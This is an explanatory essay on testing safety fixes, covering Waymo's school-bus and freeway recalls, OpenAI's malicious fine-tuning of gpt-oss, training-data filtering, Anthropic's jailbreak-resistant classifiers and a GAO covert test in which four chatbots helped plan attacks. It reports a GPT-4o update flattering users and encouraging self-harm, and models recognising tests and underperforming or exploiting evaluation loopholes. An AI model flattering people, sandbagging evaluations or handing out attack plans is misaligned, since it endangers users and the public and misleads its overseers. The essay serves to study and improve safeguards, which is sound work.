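Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last from 14 November. It believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees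 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

But the violations continued after the update. By 1 December Waymo had received 20 citations from the Austin school district since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. The first 20 came in about 15 weeks, or 1.3 a week. The next four came in six weeks that included the Christmas holiday, so about one per school week. These numbers are too small to show whether the update reduced the rate. Children were visible in the videos of seven of the first 22 incidents, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software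 update, new video shows*.

### More than one way to pass a bus

The November update could have removed only one cause of these violations. Austin's cameras recorded Waymo cars passing buses from the first week of classes in August, and Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted violations since May. Waymo didn't deploy the August release widely until mid-September, so some of the early cases must have had a different cause.

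One later case certainly involved something else, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

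The car had made the right decision by itself, and the remote check reversed it. In San Francisco the same kind of check had failed because it was slow. A designer could make wrong answers less dangerous by letting one assistant tell a car to wait but requiring a second assistant to agree before the car passes something that may be a school bus. This would add requests to the queue, so the designer would have to test it under the whole fleet's workload.

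Besides the Waymo, five human drivers passed that bus. Being better than human drivers is therefore a fairly low standard around school buses. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers for the same offence by January, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. But an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo, since its fleet drives as much as many people do. Still, a company can correct all its cars at once, so repeated violations after a fix are more worrying than the total.

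### What the regulator's query shows

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It also wants to know what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to another recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

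The word "majority" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents, which the filing marks as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The defective release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year has passed since then. If 16 incidents occurred in those nine weeks and 24 in the following 50, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters.

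Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". The claim about citations can be true even if NHTSA's count is correct, because most of the later incidents may have happened before March, or may not have led to a citation, as was the case with the first incident in Waymo's recall filing.

If the old Austin rate of about one citation a week had continued, several months of school without any would have been extremely unlikely. So the reply is good evidence of an improvement, provided the district kept checking its videos and Waymo's cars kept encountering school buses. But it would be evidence for whatever Waymo had changed by about March, while the query is about the November 2025 update.

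### How to test a fix

In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven school buses of different makes and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as a way to collect data on light patterns, so the company may not have meant it as proof of a fix.

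The test could not have proved much in any case. Suppose the two cars met a bus 240 times that day, and the faulty software passed a bus illegally once in 1,000 encounters. Even if Waymo had fixed nothing, the chance of seeing no violation would have been 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79%.

Replaying recorded violations in a simulator is a better start. Engineers should run the old software first and confirm that it repeats the violation by passing the bus. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing something that caused the violation, and the new software's success in the same scene is not evidence that the problem is fixed. They can then vary the make of the bus, its lights, the number of lanes and the behaviour of other drivers, and include remote assistants who answer late or wrongly.

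Some tests should also require the car to move. Waymo's cars used to move off because a stopped car can block a bus or an ambulance, and a fix that makes them wait in every doubtful case could cause that problem again.

Finally, someone has to count violations on the road. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 5,000 a week and the old rate of 1 violation in 1,000 encounters, there would be about five violations a week. To show that a fix has cut the rate to below a tenth of the old one, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, by the rule of three, which would take six weeks.

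Such a count is convincing only if it includes violations that nobody ticketed. All 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras, which could catch cases that Waymo's own records miss because the car never recognised the bus. Waymo and the district should also agree on the period and the pass mark before they start, or the company could wait for a month with few violations and report that one. Waymo would need to repeat at least the simulated tests for each later software release, since a new release created the original defect.

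The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads for about four hours every school morning and another four in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. No test can provide such a guarantee, but a temporary limit would have been reasonable. Waymo would have lost some rides, whereas an unproven fix left children at risk who had no say in the decision.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

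According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. In response, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

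Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. But on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

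The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news report on the filings, lists eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

These failures tend to come in groups. Of the six cars in Phoenix, five made the mistake on the same day, and all seven in the Bay Area made it on 18 May. Cars with the same software will probably misread the same cones the same way, so each car that arrives repeats the error until someone intervenes. A fleet operator could limit this by closing a stretch of road to all its cars as soon as one enters a closed lane. Testers can check this by sending a line of cars towards a staged closure and counting how many follow the first one in.

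The second recall covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that on 8 May a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Uber's software had a similar weakness in 2018: it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. A tester could check this fix by hiding the officer for one, five and twenty seconds to see whether the car keeps obeying the last signal.

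California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, but the department's public statement doesn't specify what results would be enough. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before a car reaches the cones, the test will record no incursion, so Waymo should also work out what the car would have done without the takeover.

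### A better average and a worse scenario

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were driving about two million more each week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace they would have reached about 240 million miles by mid-November 2026, and more if the fleet grew. That is still short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that they match human drivers' record on deaths, but injuries are common enough to compare over fewer miles.

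An 82% difference over so many miles is too large to be luck. Part of it could come from an unfair comparison, for example if the human figures include roads or weather that Waymo avoids. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) offers some independent support, as its analysis of federal data finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because more of the cars were on the road.

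A fleet can have such a record and still be dangerous in one kind of situation, because rare situations hardly affect an average. In the following example, human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 10 of them beside school buses. A driverless fleet covers the same distance in the same conditions. It has 82% fewer crashes everywhere else, but ten times as many beside school buses:

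| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes beside school buses | 10 | 100 |
| All other injury crashes | 990 | 178 |
| Total | 1,000 | 278 |

Waymo's fleet has 72% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. It would lose that advantage only if its crashes beside school buses were about 82 times as common as human drivers'.

Waymo's injury figures don't include its violations, because nobody was hurt when its cars passed school buses or drove into roadworks. Its average injury rate is also weak evidence of safety on freeways, because Waymo began carrying passengers there only in 2025 and so most of its miles come from other roads.

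If the injury figures are roughly right, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would probably lead to more injuries, because people would make many of the same trips in cars with human drivers. But that doesn't justify letting the fleet drive where it has repeatedly failed. California's order addresses both concerns by letting Waymo continue on surface streets while it proves that its cars can handle freeways.

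## OpenAI's open-weight model: measuring the worst a misuser could do

Waymo could update the software in every car in its fleet, and California could order those cars off the freeways. A developer that publishes a language model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, gives up this kind of control because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b.

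*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this release with an update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. In April 2025 outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than three million downloads a month.

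Safeguards don't last either, because someone who runs the model can leave out any filter around it and can remove its trained refusals by training it further (fine-tuning). According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. With enough data and training, anyone can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only increase the amount required.

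A test of the model as published is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it, it scored higher than human experts.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker would be a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

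The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version for biology, using web searches and expert material, and another for breaking into computers, using 264 practice puzzles from hacking competitions. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

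OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with open models from other developers and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

### What the fine-tuned model could do

The biology tests mostly used harmless questions that require similar skills. These are the main ones, with expert scores from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the document that accompanied the release:

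| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert |

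The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average the model performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with web search.

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed any of the five attacks on simulated networks unaided. The original gpt-oss had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. A better general model would probably be better at hacking even without training for it.

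OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked two organisations, SecureBio and METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, created the test with unpublished protocols and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

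METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made 17 of the recommendations. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, but the review's own table adds up to 8. More importantly, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them.

Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders cannot check how close the model came to them. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth, which covered published protocols. METR had found that an early version of that test overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran it on all the models.

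The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft but did not change its conclusions.

### Added risk or total risk?

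Wallace and colleagues emphasize added risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. The argument is that if an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding gpt-oss prevents no harm and deprives the public of a useful tool.

The risk a model adds depends on what other companies have already released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. When two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the tests, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The new releases had reduced the risk gpt-oss added, although its own capabilities had not changed.

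Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open model scores 40, and developers may publish anything that adds no more than 5 points. Four releases that each add 5 points would bring open models to 60 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering total risk as well. A developer could use added risk to compare releases but refuse to publish any model above a fixed level, which would at least stop the increases at some point.

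The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. The comparison with o3 probably understated the risk. OpenAI can watch how people use o3 and close their accounts, so the same ability is more dangerous in an open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold was low enough for a model nobody can recall.

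### Which attackers are credible?

Tse and colleagues divide possible misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI company. Treating these groups separately would be a mistake, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This has already happened with open image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

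An attacker with the resources of a large laboratory is also credible, but it may gain little from gpt-oss because it could train its own model. A group with more resources than OpenAI assumed but no wish to harm anyone is more worrying. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to use. OpenAI's attacker model excluded this case. It seems a plausible path to harm, and therefore part of the worst credible case, because open weights are meant to be adapted and shared in this way.

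### From test scores to laboratory work

A high score on a biology test does not prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together simulate how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence.

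The main question was how many would complete the core sequence of three tasks:

| | Language models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first of the three tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row means very little because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from language models.

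Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the group with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

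Results in the laboratory still differ greatly from results in tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

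The trial is not a worst-case test, and the researchers warn against using it as one. It measured how much language models helped an average novice, while an attacker might be more skilled or use better tools. It used models available in mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

The trial also couldn't measure whether language models lead more people to attempt something dangerous, because everyone in it had agreed to take part. If 100 people try and 5% succeed, a model that doubles the number of attempts without changing the success rate raises the number of successes from 5 to 10.

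### Why a test can understate ability

Testers can only measure the abilities they manage to bring out. Wallace and colleagues note that a determined attacker might do better than they did, because they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. A better method could bring out more ability, so their result is a lower limit on the worst case, although they were trying to find the upper limit.

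The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 22% in 12 attempts and 87% in 100. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker who searches downloaded software for weaknesses could make that many attempts. But on someone else's live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

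A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose a model can solve 60% of dangerous tasks, but it recognises half of them as tests and solves only 20% of that half. It would score 40% and pass a test with a limit of 50%, even though its true ability is above the limit.

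Testers can look for this by presenting the same task once as an exam and once as ordinary work. Malicious fine-tuning probably also helps, because it rewards success, which discourages holding back. But training can only reward an ability that the model shows at least sometimes, so a model that always failed tests it recognised could still go undetected.

Other flaws make scores too high. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

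### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Attackers can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. A program searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. One version of the filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms. Another used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

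The researchers trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter, and then attacked each one by fine-tuning it on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one, and the filter had not noticeably harmed their other abilities. Safeguards added after training were much weaker, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid them.

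This is one of the most promising results for open models, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each processor. The attacker in OpenAI's study has at least $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the test and dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker with $1 million could probably afford that too.

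Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but every defence they tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They tested only small models, on multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with less success. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn the same facts. Filtering may be even harder for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

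### Do other developers run such tests?

Malicious fine-tuning does not seem to have become standard practice. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote in November 2026 that developers should treat it as a necessary step before publishing weights. They also say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

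Their main example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order is sensible because the company could still withdraw the model during the first two stages. But their account gives no results from malicious fine-tuning, so it is not comparable to what OpenAI published about gpt-oss.

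### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

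The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. California has thus written a form of added risk into its law. This standard may be hard to apply to open models, since a developer could argue that anything an older open model can explain is already public.

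The limit applies to each incident, so a model that helped with twenty attacks that each injured five people would not reach it. Damage to the environment counts only if it also kills or injures people or destroys property.

The law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model instead of the model's danger. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues, even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level. Such a model could be capable of catastrophic harm as California defines it and still be too small for the law to cover.

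## Chatbot safeguards: from a single refusal to a whole conversation

A company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude on its own servers keeps the control that OpenAI gave up by publishing gpt-oss. The company can read what users type, block an answer, close an account or quickly replace a safeguard.

Chatbots have at least two worst credible cases. A chatbot could help someone plan an attack that kills many people, or it could encourage a suicidal user. Preventing the attack requires safeguards that withstand repeated attempts to bypass them, while protecting the suicidal user requires safeguards that still work after months of conversation, whether or not the user is trying to bypass them.

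### The safeguards around a hosted model

Developers train the model itself to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This needs no extra software, but the same network then both writes the answers and determines which to withhold.

Classifiers are separate programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

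Account monitoring tracks what one user does over many conversations. A single blocked question about explosives may come from a student, but forty in a week give staff reason to review the account and perhaps suspend it.

The last safeguard is a route to human help, such as a crisis line number or a notice to a teenager's parents. Like the safety driver in a test car, this fallback works only if someone is ready to take over.

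### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published some of the most detailed tests of such filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to write thousands of sample questions and answers, and the researchers train the input and output classifiers on these. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

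The researchers first held a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

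In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the lighter version for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The version that was practical to use therefore did not match the prototype's clean record.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing, runs on every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not by itself cause a refusal. If the stronger classifier adds 20% to the computing for an exchange and runs on only one exchange in twenty, it adds 1% on average.

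| | Prototype | Version of early 2025 | Successor of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | About 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | Too many for general use | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | Too much for general use | 23.7% | About 1% |

In a million harmless conversations, the 2025 version would needlessly refuse about 3,800 and the successor about 500. The hours of testing are harder to compare, because an expert can find more in an hour than a beginner can in a week. These tests also provide little evidence about dangers outside the constitution. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a model may be much easier to misuse for something else.

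### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can bring expertise and access that the public doesn't have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, and tests of ChatGPT Agent, a version that uses websites on the user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker, but when it combined the two flaws with a weakness in the AI, its attack succeeded about half the time. Testers would probably have missed this attack if they had tested each protection separately.

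The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the time for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Seven hours of work would deter a casual misuser, but a determined one could easily put in that much time.

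### What persistence does to a good filter

Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past a filter, just as they raise the chance that a model solves a hard puzzle. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If a second filter also stops 99% of attempts and fails independently of the first, an attempt passes both only 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success in 500 falls to about 5%.

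But two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same things. What matters is how often the second filter misses an attempt that has already passed the first:

| Share of the first filter's misses that also pass the second | At least one success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 100% (the same weakness) | 99.3% |

A developer can measure this share by collecting attacks that get past the first filter and running them through the second. Reporting that each filter stops 99% of attacks is not enough, because both may miss the same attacks, just as two alarms connected to one sensor both fail if the sensor fails.

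Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If the company suspends an account after 20 attempts, a user facing the single filter has an 18% chance of success instead of 99.3%. A user with 25 accounts can still make 500 attempts, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same blocked message 500 times may achieve nothing, so the calculation can overstate the risk. But an attacker also learns from each refusal and can share whatever works, so thousands of easy successes may follow the first.

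### The covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried this kind of persistence on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814, released 18 November 2026) reports that all four chatbots supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack.

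GAO used two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. The investigators chose the platforms using survey and web-traffic data and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO does not reveal its prompts or which company's chatbot produced which result.

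Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past them with methods that GAO calls common, and got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable.

Account monitoring did little to limit the attempts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A user who had already copied an answer could still use it after it was removed.

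GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded the previous December that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In the covert test, people posing as ordinary customers got past the safeguards of all four leading products in a day or less.

### What GAO did not test

Four successes in four tries are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate. If such attempts worked less than about 47% of the time, the chance of four in a row would be below 5%. So the test suggests that a skilled team would succeed at least about half the time, but we can't use it to rank the companies because it included only one scenario per platform.

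The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that the report does not consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what people added. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Both points can be right. A tester who wants to know how much the chatbot contributed has to keep its output separate from people's additions from the start.

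Anthropic's objection is more important. GAO had no baseline, so it could not measure "uplift", how much more a person achieves with the chatbot than without it. GAO said in its summary that the platforms produced in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. But according to IBTimes UK, GAO also said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The claim about weeks or months is therefore a judgement, though perhaps a reasonable one. GAO could have tested it by giving a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine, like the internet-only group in the laboratory trial of novices.

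GAO also did not test whether an attack would succeed. It left some instructions unchecked and changed some of its checks for safety reasons, which was clearly right. Some outputs contained mistakes that an attacker might not have noticed.

### How the companies replied

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Their other replies show that a company and an attacker can count results very differently.

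One company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with GAO. About a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and most of the rest steered the user towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO's Kevin Walsh was unimpressed, because the investigators still got what they wanted.

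OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and FedScoop reports that the company found three that fell short of its policies. If both figures come from the same review, more than 99% of the responses met OpenAI's own standard and the safeguards still failed, much as in the example of the 99% filter.

OpenAI then replayed the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused the ones behind those three responses. This is a useful first check, but nobody outside the company has verified the result. The test has the same weakness as Uber's and Cruise's simulations of their own crashes, because the engineers knew which cases the new version had to pass. Replaying recorded prompts also can't show how the model would respond when a person tries something else after a refusal.

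SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. This may be true on average, but an attacker can buy a subscription for very little, so a paid account is a poor reason for weaker safeguards against mass-casualty attacks.

Anthropic said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that the company also asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. GAO had good reasons to keep its methods out of a public report, but a company cannot show that it has fixed the weakness without knowing those methods. Sharing them privately with the company would solve most of this problem.

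### A plan is only one step

An attacker with a plan still has to obtain materials, build or prepare something that works, and avoid being caught. Walsh told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that a chatbot can't go to the shop for anyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* argues that how much the failure matters depends on the defences behind the chatbot, and adds that most of those are unfinished.

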